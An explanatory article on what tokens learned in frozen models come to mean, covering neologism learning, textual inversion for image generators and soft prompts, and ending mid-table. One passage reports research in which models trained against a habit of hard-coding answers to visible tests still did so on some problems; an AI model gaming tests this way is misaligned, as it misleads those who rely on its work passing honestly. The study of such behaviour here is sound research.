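# What a newly learned token means to a trained model

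## How a new token is learned, and why the examples do not settle its meaning

A learned token is a new vocabulary item that people add to an AI model after its training has ended. They collect examples of what they want the token to stand for, such as very short answers or one particular toy in a few photographs. Then they fit a single list of numbers until the model reproduces the examples whenever the token appears in its input. Nothing else in the model changes, so the technique takes little compute and is easy to undo. But it is hard to know what the token means, because the examples have several features in common and the fitting procedure has no information about which of them people intended.

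### One new vector in a frozen model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters the model as its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned during training. In Mistral 7B, an openly available model, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The embeddings form a table with one column per token. The model's later layers work only with these numbers, not with the spelling of the word.

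Adding a word therefore means adding a column. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed this to build a shared language with models, on the premise that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then tested the idea at length on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. They froze the model, leaving all its existing parameters unchanged, and gave the new token a copy of the embedding of an unrelated existing word, its starting word. They appended the sentence "Give me a ⟨new token⟩ answer" to each of 700 questions and paired each question with three answers that showed the concept, for instance answers one sentence long, which made 2,100 examples.

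The fitting itself needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions match the examples. The simplest one is

L(e) = −log p(y | x, e),

where x is the question with the new token in it, y is the example answer, and e is the new embedding. If the model gives the next token of the example answer a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss; at a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.7. For every number in e, one can calculate how the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Those slopes together are the gradient, and gradient descent takes a small step against it, again and again:

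e ← e − η · ∇L(e),

with η as the step size. The calculation runs backwards through every layer of the model, but only e moves.

Learning a new token requires adjusting very few numbers. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) fitted 4,096 numbers for one token in Mistral 7B, while a common lightweight form of retraining adjusted about 3.4 million. The same procedure works for image generators, with pictures as the examples, and for soft prompts, which are sequences of fitted vectors placed before a model's input.

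### What the examples leave open

For anyone who wants to rely on a learned token, its meaning is its effect on the model across all the sentences and inputs in which it could occur. This fits the idea on which Hewitt and colleagues rest their method, the linguist J. R. Firth's thesis that the contexts of a word define its meaning. But an ordinary word gets its embedding from a vast range of contexts. The learned token gets 2,100, and all of them contain the same request. (The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a related problem about translation, where a few shared scenes fail to fix what a foreign word refers to.)

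Good scores on questions like the training examples do not settle what a token means to the model. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained four tokens in the same way to stand for a bad programming habit, hard-coding the answer to a visible test. In a later round of training, they labeled bad examples with each token, hoping the model would show the habit only when the label was present. The model still hard-coded answers unprompted on 4% of new problems with one token and 14% with another. The tokens' accuracy on questions like the training examples did not predict this difference.

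The smallest example that shows the problem has an embedding of just two numbers, a and b. Suppose people want a token for brief answers, and every brief answer they collect also happens to be blunt. Bluntness is then a shortcut feature: it accompanies the intended concept in the training examples but is no part of it. Let the frozen model register brevity as x_c and bluntness as x_s, and let its response to the token be

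response = a·x_c + b·x_s.

Both features are present in every training example, so x_c = x_s = 1, and the target response is 2. The squared-error loss is therefore (a + b − 2)², which is zero whenever a + b = 2. The solutions (a, b) include (2, 0), where the token means only brevity, (0, 2), where it means only bluntness, every mixture in between, and pairs such as (5, −3). Training on more brief, blunt answers would not narrow these solutions, because each answer gives the same equation.

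Gradient descent still ends at a particular pair of values, which depends on where it starts. The slope of the loss is 2(a + b − 2) for both a and b, so each step moves them by the same amount. From (0, 0), with a step size of 0.1, they move to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), and settle at (1, 1). If training instead starts from a word already associated with bluntness, such as "rude", at (0, 1), the gap between the two numbers stays at 1 and the fit ends at (0.5, 1.5).

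Both tokens give a response of exactly 2 on the training examples, so those examples cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a contrast case, a test item in which either the intended concept or the shortcut is present without the other. For example, a brief but polite answer has x_c = 1 and x_s = 0. The token that started at (0, 0) gives it a response of 1, and the token that started at "rude" gives it 0.5, while the intended response is 2.

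*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows the general result for linear models and losses such as squared error. When gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to its starting point, whatever the step size. If it started at (2, 0), it would stay there and have the correct embedding, but someone who already had a word with that embedding would have little need for a new one.

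The result also depends on the frozen model, which may register one feature more strongly than the other. Suppose it registers bluntness three times as strongly, so that x_s = 3 in training, and we raise the target to 10 to keep the numbers whole. The slope for b is now three times the slope for a, and from (0, 0) the fit ends at (1, 3). The concept supplies 1 of the 10 and the shortcut supplies 3 × 3 = 9. The shortcut supplies nine times as much because b grows three times as fast as a, and each unit of b adds three times as much to the response. A brief, polite answer therefore gets a response of 1 instead of 10.

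### Examples, starting word and frozen model

The examples, the starting word, and what the frozen model already responded to together determined the result in the toy case. Each has a measurable counterpart in real models.

Variety in the examples matters more than their number. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) taught a small language model several operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding one to each, and then froze it. They fitted new tokens, using 20 vectors for each operation, for operations the model lacked, including one that turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1. They then tested whether the model could combine the new operation with a familiar one that had never accompanied it in training. The model succeeded 36% of the time when the tokens had been trained on the new operation alone, 60% when training included combinations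 of up to two operations, and 85% when it included combinations of up to three. All three cases used 100,000 training examples.

Adding a single contrast case to training, a brief, polite answer with a target of 10, would also settle the toy example, because (10, 0) would become the only perfect fit. But if one example in twenty is of this kind, gradient descent first moves almost exactly to (1, 3), as before, and then towards (10, 0) at about a two-hundredth of the speed. Stopping once the loss had nearly flattened would therefore produce a token for bluntness. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proved for linear networks that features shared by the majority of examples are learned faster in this sense. They also found that such features keep more influence after training, provided the examples within each group vary enough, and their experiments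 gave similar results for nonlinear networks.

The evidence on whether the starting point matters is more mixed. Berthon and colleagues got the 85% just mentioned when they started their odd-and-even tokens from the average embedding of the known operations, and 63% when they started from random numbers. For another operation, which shifts the digits to the right, the choice barely mattered (72% against 70%).

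When a model is frozen, a new embedding can only draw on what the model already contains. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) formalizes this by treating a new token as a weighted combination of existing embeddings, so that learning the token means finding the weights. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) fitted one token to the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower and another to a 35-page article about an "Austral Tower" in Montevideo, which does not exist. With the Eiffel token, which only had to select knowledge already in the model, the model correctly answered questions about the architect and the location. With the Austral token, it identified the subject as a landmark tower in Uruguay but made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article.

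Which of two competing features a model relies on also depends on how strongly it responds to each. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data with two features and varied how easily a network could extract each one. When both features indicated the right label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one that was easier to extract. If the difference in ease was large enough, they relied on that feature too heavily even when it was the less reliable of the two. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, which seems to conflict with the nine-to-one split above.

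The results conflict because the data differ. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the two features sometimes disagree, and a linear model can use those cases to weigh them properly. In the toy example they never disagree, so sensitivity alone determines how credit is divided between them. Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks lack the bias also assumes that examples within a class vary little, which Lim and colleagues do not assume.

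Real models are not linear like the toy model. A learned embedding passes through dozens of layers before the output, and the effect of each number in it depends on all the others and on the surrounding words. The optimiser also matters. Park and colleagues, like Africa and Holmes, used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each number separately. In the toy model with the stronger shortcut, that rescaling would move a and b equally and end near (2.5, 2.5), with the shortcut supplying 7.5 of the 10 instead of 9. Only a weaker point carries over to real models, which is that when two features always occur together, something other than the fit to the examples determines which one the token stands for.

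### What the vector can end up standing for

Ideally, the token comes to mean the intended concept. No finite set of tests can prove that it has, but success in uses far from the training examples is evidence that it has, as when the digit operations worked in new combinations.

The vector may instead pick up a shortcut feature, or fail to separate it from the concept. Africa and Holmes trained a token for harassment on pairs of replies to forum posts, one toxic and the other a civil rewrite by a language model. The replies in each pair differed in register as well as toxicity. When the model had to name the behaviour in a reply, the harassment tokens scored only 0.44, while most of the other tokens scored 0.69 to 1.00 on two of the three models. Africa and Holmes suspect that the harassment tokens never separated toxicity from register.

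A third possibility is that the token retains something of its starting word. In one of their three models, OLMo, a token for reckless sports advice that started as "thing" stayed close to "thing" throughout. When asked what the token meant, the model most often answered "entity" or "object", much as it did for an untrained copy of "thing". Hewitt and colleagues may have seen something similar. They started a token from the embedding of "single" and trained it to produce answers full of the word "like". The model's synonyms for the token were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Confirming that these came from the starting word would take a second run with a different one. The token still produced "like" about as often as the training answers did, so a token can retain something of its starting word and still produce the intended behaviour.

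The vector can also memorise a text instead of capturing a concept. Sastre and Rosá point out that a vector fitted to a single text can make a frozen model reproduce that text word for word. They hypothesise that using many differing definitions will prevent this, because no one vector can make the model reproduce all of them and the best compromise should be something general. The invented tower example shows that a vector can capture a general theme but lose the details.

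Finally, the token may be a switch that works only in the sentence it was trained in. Hewitt and colleagues measured how far a token moves the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the training answers. Tokens trained on a single request covered 101% of the distance when the request was the same, 75% when it was worded differently, and 52% when it combined two learned tokens. Africa and Holmes trained tokens only in "Give me a ⟨new token⟩ answer", then tested whether the model could use them to tell which answers showed the concept. In 11 of 12 trials the tokens fell short of the pass mark. Conversely, tokens that they trained mainly on questions about answers let the model recognise reckless advice almost perfectly, but in two of the three models those tokens did little as instructions to produce it.

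Some tokens are less brittle. Park and colleagues trained one, "~kidmode", on answers simple enough for schoolchildren. Asking for a "not ~kidmode" answer produced more technical prose, and asking for an "anti-~kidmode" answer produced prose that was more technical still, so the token's effect was graded rather than on-off. But the training contrasted the simple answers with highly technical ones, so a token that meant only "free of jargon" would have produced the same results.

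## A word learned from a few pictures

Fitting a single vector in a frozen model became widely known through image generation. People wanted pictures of their own cat or favourite mug, but a written description loses most of what makes it recognisable. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) proposed learning a new word for the particular cat or mug instead, a procedure they called textual inversion. Pictures also make a learned token's meaning easier to study, because anyone can prompt the model with the token and look at the images it generates.

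### How textual inversion works

Gal and colleagues used a model that makes pictures by removing noise. During its training, software compressed each picture into an array of numbers z and mixed in random noise ε. The network learned to predict the noise from the mixture and the picture's caption. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and subtracts its estimate of the noise in many small steps, using the prompt to help make each estimate.

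For textual inversion, the user supplies three to five photographs of the thing, preferably with different backgrounds and poses. The new token, written S\*, starts with the embedding of a rough one-word description, such as "sculpture" or "cat". Each training step takes a photograph, adds noise to it, and places S\* in a stock sentence such as "A photo of S\*" or "A rendition of S\*". It then adjusts the embedding e to reduce the reconstruction loss:

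L(e) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y, e))‖².

Here z_t is the noisy picture, t is the noise level, and y is the stock sentence. c(y, e) is the output for y from the frozen text encoder (the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers). ε_θ is the network's prediction, and E is the average over photographs, sentences and noise. Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 steps per token, which took about two hours.

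Afterwards, S\* works in new sentences, such as "an oil painting of S\*". Gal and colleagues also fitted tokens for an artist's style, by giving the model several works in that style and changing the stock sentence to "A painting in the style of S\*". The sentence around the token therefore helps determine which features of the pictures the vector captures.

The stock sentences for objects are supposed to be neutral, but they include both "a photo of a clean S\*" and "a photo of a dirty S\*", and training picks among them at random. The same photograph is the target with either adjective, so a vector that overrides the adjective should fit better than one that lets the adjective change the image. This may be one small reason why learned tokens tend to dominate the other words in a sentence, a problem that later work has measured.

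### Why the loss rewards whatever the pictures share

The network receives the mixture z_t = √s · z + √(1 − s) · ε, where z is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and s is the share of signal left, which falls towards zero as the noise grows. For a given z_t, a prediction of the noise implies a guess at the picture, and the error in one equals the error in the other times a factor that depends only on s. The loss falls whenever the token supplies information about the photographs that the noise has hidden and the rest of the sentence does not reveal.

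Suppose someone wants a token for a toy, and one number in z is 1 if the wall behind the toy is orange and 0 if it isn't. Noise has hidden this number, and without the token the model guesses 0. If all four photographs show the orange wall, the average squared error is 1, and a token that conveys "orange" cuts it to 0. If three of the four show it, the best value for the token to convey is 0.75, which cuts the error from 0.75 to about 0.19. If only one shows it, the best value is 0.25, which cuts the error from 0.25 to about 0.19. The reduction is the square of the share of photographs with the wall, so varying the backgrounds greatly reduces the benefit of encoding the wall in the token, but doesn't quite eliminate it.

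Encoding the toy's own shape and colour lowers the loss in the same way. The formula measures error over the whole picture without marking which part is the toy, so a large wall can contribute more to the loss than a small toy. *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason that textual inversion picks up objects from the background.

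The size of the reward also depends on the model's default guess. If that guess had already been "orange", there would have been no reward for conveying it. So a token encodes what the photographs share that the model would not have drawn by default, whether or not the user cares about it.

Gal and colleagues used this method to reduce the gender and ethnic bias in the model's pictures of doctors, which it had learned from its training data. They fitted a new token to a small, more diverse set of pictures, and the model drew visibly more varied doctors with it. They showed unselected samples but gave no counts. Fitting would also have favored any other feature the chosen pictures shared, such as a white coat or a plain backdrop, and they did not report checking for that.

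### Keeping the background out

Gal and colleagues anticipated the problem of backgrounds and tried giving each photograph its own token in addition to the shared one, S\*. The stock sentence became "A photo of S\* with S_i", where S_i appeared only with photograph i, and they fitted all the tokens together. They expected S\* to represent the object and each S_i to represent the background of its photograph. Neither this nor any other extension they tried improved on learning a single vector.

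Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptPrism*, point to a weakness in such a scheme. The reconstruction loss requires only that the two tokens together reproduce the photograph. A private token can therefore memorise its whole photograph and leave the shared token with nothing to convey. Their remedy is a second loss:

L_excl = E ‖ε_θ(z_t^(j), t, S_i) − ε_θ(z_t^(j), t, ∅)‖², with j ≠ i,

where ∅ is an empty prompt. It penalises the private token of photograph i for changing the model's prediction on any other photograph j. A feature common to all the photographs would change those predictions, so the private tokens have to drop it, and the shared token takes it up.

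On a benchmark of 30 subjects, the method's pictures scored 0.210 for resemblance to the subject, while the best of five earlier methods scored 0.182. Its pictures matched the prompt as well as those of the best earlier method. The method also retrains some layers of the image generator, which may account for part of the gain.

This method defines the concept as whatever the photographs have in common, including any background they share. If every photograph showed a dog against the same orange background, training could lead the token to represent both the dog and the background. Adding a photograph of the dog against a different background should help separate the two, because the orange would no longer be common to every photograph.

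Other methods specify which part of the picture to fit the token to. *Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation* (2025) multiplies the error by a mask that is 1 on the subject and 0 elsewhere. It also uses the opposite mask to fit a separate token for each photograph to everything outside the subject.

*Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) fitted a token to a picture's background. The prompt "A photo of [Vbackground]" then reproduced most of the background's visual detail, though here too training had changed the generator as well as the token. The method did worse with very small objects, because their thin masks gave the tokens too little to learn from. It also failed to reproduce everything in crowded scenes, such as one with a person, a handbag, a cake and a dining table.

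A mask separates features by location, so it cannot exclude the many shortcut features that occupy the same place as the intended concept. If a dog is sitting in every photograph, for example, the mask includes its pose along with the dog.

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, ran into a related difficulty while trying to stop an image classifier from relying on a shortcut. The classifier had to tell blond from non-blond hair in portraits of celebrities, and almost all the blond people in its training set were women. To correct for this, the researchers used one program to mark the hair in existing portraits and an image generator to repaint it from a prompt containing a learned token for non-blond hair. They then retrained the classifier on the results.

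But they had fitted that token to whole portraits of non-blond women. When the program marked the face along with the hair, the generator repainted both and again produced a non-blond woman. The token had encoded the face as well as the hair, which didn't show when the mask covered only the hair.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues took the training portraits from the group they wanted more pictures of, so that an accidentally repainted face would still belong to the right group. A token that changes more than intended can still be useful. In a similar task with birds, the classifier's accuracy on its worst group rose from 88.9% without a learned token to 93% with one fitted to 30 pictures, but only to 90.3% with one fitted to 40.

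Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, have the same problem when people fit tokens for their own belongings. *Personalize Your Large Vision-language Models With In-context Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes that reference pictures often contain other objects and complex backgrounds, and that earlier methods crop the pictures or add a second image encoder. *MC-LLaVA* (2025) masks out the background before averaging the picture's features into starting values for its tokens, so the fitting at least begins from the subject.

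It is easier to show that some background enters a token than to establish how much. Most of the available measurements are of one consequence, how much the rest of the prompt still affects the picture.

### Likeness against editability

Gal and colleagues scored their tokens for likeness and editability. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that place pictures and texts in a common space so that matching ones lie close together. For likeness, they generated 64 pictures from "A photo of S\*" and compared them with the training photographs. For editability, they generated pictures from prompts such as "A photo of S\* on the moon" and compared them with the prompt, leaving out S\*.

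Improving one score tended to lower the other. Embeddings that stayed close to those of ordinary words were easy to edit but missed details of the object, while more distant embeddings gave a better likeness but followed the prompt poorly. A lower learning rate, or a penalty for moving away from the starting word, made tokens more editable. Using two or three vectors for the object instead of one made them less editable. A survey in which people ranked the pictures, with 600 responses per question, showed the same trade-off.

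The likeness score compares whole pictures, so a token that reproduces both the cat and the carpet under it can score higher than one that reproduces only the cat. Part of the measured likeness may therefore come from background the token has learned. *ConceptPrism* masks the reference pictures before scoring for this reason.

Gal and colleagues varied the number of photographs of one sculpture from 1 to 25 and got the best results with about five. Larger sets moved the embedding farther from those of ordinary words and made it less editable, with little gain in likeness. The test used a single object and did not control how much the backgrounds differed, so it does not necessarily contradict the benefit of varied examples.

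At each place in the picture, the generator gives every token in the prompt a weight, called attention, that determines how much the token influences the result there. To see why learned tokens override the prompt, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance*, measured the share of attention that went to the subject's token, for 39 subjects with 25 prompts each. When that token was an ordinary word such as "dog", attention was spread fairly evenly. When it was a learned token, it received a median of 86% of the attention, and the words for the rest of the scene together received less than 10%.

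As training went on, the learned token's share grew and likeness improved, but the pictures matched the prompt less well. Going from one vector to five raised the learned tokens' combined share and made the pictures follow the prompt less. Some researchers had suspected that likeness and matching the prompt conflicted because one vector was too small to hold a detailed object, and that more vectors would help. This result makes that explanation seem unlikely.

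The remedy fits the token without a sentence around it and generates from two prompts in parallel, one for the subject and one for the scene. The subject's prompt can still carry background from the reference photographs into the scene, so the method masks that background during generation. This suggests that dominance and absorbed background are separate faults, since a token that no longer dominates the sentence can still bring in its background.

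Zhang and colleagues argue that absorbed background makes the embedding dominate by pushing it out of the region where ordinary, easily combined words lie. They combined ten learned concepts with 80 everyday ones, as in a prompt for a particular cat and a dog, and generated 16,000 pictures. Their score for whether the requested concepts appeared was only 0.032 with textual inversion. It rose to 0.284 when they drew the embedding towards ordinary words and limited where in the picture each token could attract attention.

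### A teapot the model could draw but not recognise

Many versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, so the same learned token can be used for both drawing and recognition. To recognise a particular teapot, one compares a photograph with the texts "image of a \* teapot" and "image of a teapot" and picks whichever text is closer. Perera, Trager and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* with a token they had fitted by reconstruction alone.

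With the token, the model drew the teapot well but recognised none of the photographs of it, which all lay closer to the plain text. Photographs of ordinary teapots also lay closer to the plain text, which was correct, so the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) was 50%, no better than guessing.

That was an extreme case. For five objects, Perera and colleagues also measured how often a picture of the right object ranked above a picture of an ordinary object of its kind. The average was 59%, compared with 50% for guessing, but the standard deviation was 42 points. The rankings must have been mostly right for some objects and mostly wrong for others.

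There is no reason to expect a token trained with the reconstruction loss to work for recognition, because the loss never compares the teapot with any other teapot. Generation and recognition also use the text encoder differently. The generator uses the encoder's output for every token, while recognition uses a single summary of the whole text.

Gal and colleagues found the reverse failure in PALAVRA, an earlier method that fits tokens to tell objects apart. Pictures generated from its tokens did not capture the object accurately. They point out that knowing a mug is black and white, with marks that look like text, may be enough to distinguish it from other things.

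The teapot token also failed to combine with other words. The pictures for "image of a \* teapot on a beach" and "image of a \* teapot on sink" looked very similar. Across several objects and ten settings, a program identified the requested setting from the picture 11.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing, and the object 97.5% of the time.

Perera and colleagues then compared the embedding with those of words that can describe a teapot, such as "blue" and "ceramic". Its norm, the length of the vector, was more than 50 times theirs on average, and its direction had little similarity to any of theirs.

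They made two changes. The first was an added classification loss. They had the generator draw ordinary teapots from the plain prompt and trained the token so that the real photographs lay closer to "image of a \* teapot" and the generated ones closer to "image of a teapot". The total loss was

λ_SD · L_reconstruction + λ_CE · L_classification,

where the two λ values set the balance. With a weight of 0.001 on classification and 1 on reconstruction, the token recognised 100% of the particular teapot's photographs and 93.3% of ordinary teapots. The added loss also shortened the vector considerably, but its direction still had little in common with those of attribute words.

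The other change restricted where the embedding could lie. Perera and colleagues supposed that words which combine well with "teapot" occupy a small part of the embedding space. They took 100 suitable attribute words, found the main directions in which their embeddings differ, and projected the learned embedding onto these:

e ← P(e − μ) + μ,

where μ is the average attribute embedding and P removes everything outside those directions. This brought the norm into the normal range for words. With both changes, the program identified the requested setting 45.6% of the time and the object 94.2% of the time, and the ranking score for recognition rose from 59% to 99%.

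The results also depend on the frozen model. With a different text encoder, BERT, and the same method, the setting was right 74.3% of the time but the object only 62.1%. The main experiments also fitted ten vectors for each object, so the results are not strictly about single tokens.

The classification loss makes the token useful for recognition, but it does not ensure that the token picks out the teapot itself. The real photographs differ from the generated teapots in the teapot's shape and colour, but also in background, lighting and having been taken with a camera. A token that captures any of these differences lowers the loss. Held-out photographs from the same small set may share the same surroundings, so a high recognition score on them cannot rule out that the token captures those surroundings.

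Perera and colleagues suggest a partial check before searching a collection with the token. The user can have the model draw the search query and see whether the drawing includes features that the training pictures just happened to share.

Harder negative examples make the recognition test more informative. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) trains tokens for personal objects in a frozen vision-language model, using questions about whether the object is present. The negative examples are pictures of the same distractors that appear in its benchmarks, with more than ten views of each. Accuracy on validation pictures was above 95% for every object. If the distractors are cups, a token that means only "cup" can't pass this test. A token could still pass by encoding any feature that separates this cup from those distractors, and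 a new look-alike might share that feature.

### Why an over-long vector drowns out its sentence

The great length that Perera and colleagues found is common in textual inversion. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, report lengths (norms) that often exceed 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary words. They argue that length carries little meaning. The nearest neighbours of "apple" in the embedding table are "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg" when measured by direction, but unrelated fragments such as "altrin" and "heartnews" when measured by plain distance, which also depends on length.

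Their explanation of why length does harm starts from the structure of the text encoder. It passes each token's vector x through a series of blocks, and each block adds an update:

x_next = x + F(Norm(x)).

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size, so multiplying x by ten does not change Norm(x). F is the part of the block that does the computing, including the attention through which information from other words comes in. When the token enters the first block, its vector is

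x = m · v + p,

where v is a direction of length 1, m is the norm of the embedding, and p is a vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence.

A large m first weakens the information about position. Norm's output doesn't depend on the overall length of its input, so Norm(m · v + p) equals Norm(v + p/m). When m is large, the effect of position therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Raising m from 0.4 to 20 makes p/m fifty times smaller.

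Kim and colleagues confirmed this by training a small classifier to predict a token's position from the output of the first Norm. The classifier was right every time for ordinary tokens but almost never for tokens learned through textual inversion.

A large m also limits how far the blocks can change the vector's direction. F always receives an input of standard size, so its output cannot exceed some length B, however long x is. As long as x is longer than B, one block can turn it by at most

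arcsin(B / ‖x‖).

An update of length 1 turns a vector of length 2 by about 27 degrees if the two are at right angles, but it turns a vector of length 20 by only about 3 degrees. The other words influence the token's vector only through these updates, so a very long vector keeps much the same direction through the encoder whatever the other words are.

The measured effect is milder than in this example. Kim and colleagues found that each block turned the long vectors from textual inversion by 21.33 degrees on average, and the normal-length vectors from their own method by 33.52 degrees. The long vectors turned about a third less but still turned considerably, so the encoder's updates must be fairly large even compared with a norm of 20.

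Both mechanisms concern the learned token's own vector. They can explain why an adjective such as "purple" fails to modify the object, but they don't fully explain why a painting of a dog in a Santa hat comes out without the hat. "Hat" has its own token, whose vector has a normal length, so something else must also suppress it. *Decoupled Guidance* reports that the generator gives most of its attention to the learned token and little to the words around it, which is a plausible cause.

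Shortening the vectors after training tests the role of length more directly. Kim and colleagues scaled finished tokens down to the average norm of ordinary words without changing their directions. On the image generator SDXL, the score for following the prompt rose from 0.292 to 0.466, which supports their account, but likeness fell from 0.561 to 0.243. The fitting had found a direction that worked at a norm above 20 but much less well at the norm of an ordinary word.

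### Fitting only the direction

Kim and colleagues therefore fix the embedding's length before training begins. The embedding is e = m\* · v, where m\* is the average norm of the model's vocabulary embeddings, and only the direction v changes. v starts as the direction of a word for the object's class, such as "dog". At each step, the procedure calculates the gradient, removes the part that points along v (which would only change the length), steps against what remains, and rescales v to length 1. A small constant pull towards the class word also keeps v from drifting too far.

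| Method on SDXL | Likeness | Following the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 |
| Textual inversion, shortened afterwards | 0.243 | 0.466 |
| Direction only, no pull | 0.507 | 0.436 |
| Direction only, standard pull | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| Direction only, five times the pull | 0.278 | 0.688 |

Fixing the vector's length from the start reduces likeness much less than shortening it afterwards. The pull toward an ordinary word then lowers likeness further but makes the images follow the prompt better, so part of the improvement over textual inversion comes from staying close to that word. The choice of word also affects both scores. When Kim and colleagues had a vision-language model suggest one or two words for each object, likeness rose from 0.450 to 0.520 and the score for following the prompt fell from 0.522 to 0.391.

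In a survey with 96 valid responses, people preferred the direction-only pictures to those from textual inversion on both counts, including likeness, even though their automatic likeness score was lower. This may be because people judged the object, while copied surroundings also raised the automatic score.

Some work on language models also limits the norm of learned tokens by penalizing large norms. In either kind of model, a normal norm makes it easier for the rest of the sentence to affect the token, but doesn't determine which features the token stands for. The reconstruction loss still covers the whole photograph, and the embedding space has a direction for "this dog in front of an orange wall", just as it may have one for "this dog".

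The earlier example with two numbers, a for the concept and b for the shortcut, shows the gap. Every pair with a + b = 2 fitted the examples. Fixing the length at 2 adds the condition a² + b² = 4, which leaves only (2, 0), the pure concept, and (0, 2), the pure shortcut. The loss is zero for both.

The pull towards the class word gives some protection against learning the orange walls, because "dog" has little to do with them. But "dog" has equally little to do with the markings that distinguish this dog from others, so the pull weakens those too. The class word can also bring in its own shortcuts. A token for a particular doctor would be pulled towards the same bias in "doctor" that Gal and colleagues tried to remove.

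Better scores for following the prompt don't show that the background has gone, either. A prompt that asks for a beach tests whether the sentence can override the orange wall. If the prompt doesn't specify a place, the wall may return. A more direct test would fit two tokens to the same toy, one from photographs against an orange wall and one from photographs against a blue wall, and then prompt each with "a photo of S\*". If everything else about the two fits was the same and each token reproduced its own wall, the difference must have come from the photographs' backgrounds.

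## Soft prompts whose nearest words mislead

People can see what a learned token means to an image generator by generating pictures with it. A vector fitted to a language model produces no picture, but it lies in the same space as the embeddings of ordinary words, so people can look up the closest ones. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly on soft prompts, the sequences of fitted vectors that make a frozen model perform a task. The nearest words often look meaningful, but they can give an entirely wrong idea of what the prompt does.

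### Prompt tuning and the nearest word

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced a simple way of fitting soft prompts. They placed k new vectors P (100 by default) in front of the embeddings of each input to T5, a family of language models from Google, and adjusted only P. The loss, L(P), is the same kind as for a single learned token, but here many vectors change together and come before every input.

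On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, prompt tuning of the largest T5 performed as well as retraining all 11 billion of its parameters. Even a prompt of one learned vector gave strong results with that model.

To find out what the prompts had learned, Lester and colleagues listed the five vocabulary words closest in direction to each fitted vector. The lists were coherent. One contained "Technology", "technologies" and "technological", and another contained "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space had no such clusters, which suggested to the researchers that the fitted vectors were "word-like".

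A coherent cluster of nearest words is weaker evidence of a soft prompt's meaning than it looks. Related words already lie close together, so any vector near "technology" will also be near "technologies". The cluster shows that the vector lies in a region that words occupy, but not how the model uses the vector.

The neighbours also often included the class labels, the words the model had to choose between when answering. If a vector started from a label's embedding, the label may be nearby for that reason. But labels also appeared near vectors that had started from random numbers or common words, so training must have moved those vectors closer to the labels.

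Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, had many neighbours such as "science" and "engineering". About a fifth of the questions concern nature or science. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may partly prime the model for a scientific context. If so, the prompt had picked up a topic common in the training questions, which isn't part of the task itself.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the nearest words of 100-vector BoolQ prompts for a small T5. They are mostly Romanian words and fragments (T5's vocabulary covers Romanian), with "yes" scattered throughout. The words form no intelligible instruction when read in order.

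With the best of these prompts, the model answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 38% without a prompt. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a prompt that made the model always answer "yes" would score the same. If that happened, the "yes" scattered among the nearest words was the only informative part of the reading, but confirming this would require looking at the model's answers.

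### Prompts that read as almost any text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked how far the nearest words could depart from the task. They hypothesised that for any model, task and prompt length there is a small margin Δ such that, for every text t of that length, some soft prompt has two properties:

1. Its loss on new examples is within Δ of the loss of the best soft prompt.
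2. Its nearest words are exactly t.

The text can be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it. To find such prompts, they added a penalty for distance from the text to the usual loss:

L′(P) = L(P) + γ · ‖P − E(t)‖² / k,

where E(t) is the sequence of embeddings of the text's k tokens and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They started the search at E(t) itself and used γ = 0.01 in the main experiments. To read the result, they took the word whose embedding had the highest dot product with each vector.

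Khashabi and colleagues used a frozen GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five text classification tasks. Of the 62 target texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text. For each task and text, they trained prompts with the penalty and, for comparison, prompts of the same length without it. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

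| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative loss | Overlap with target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
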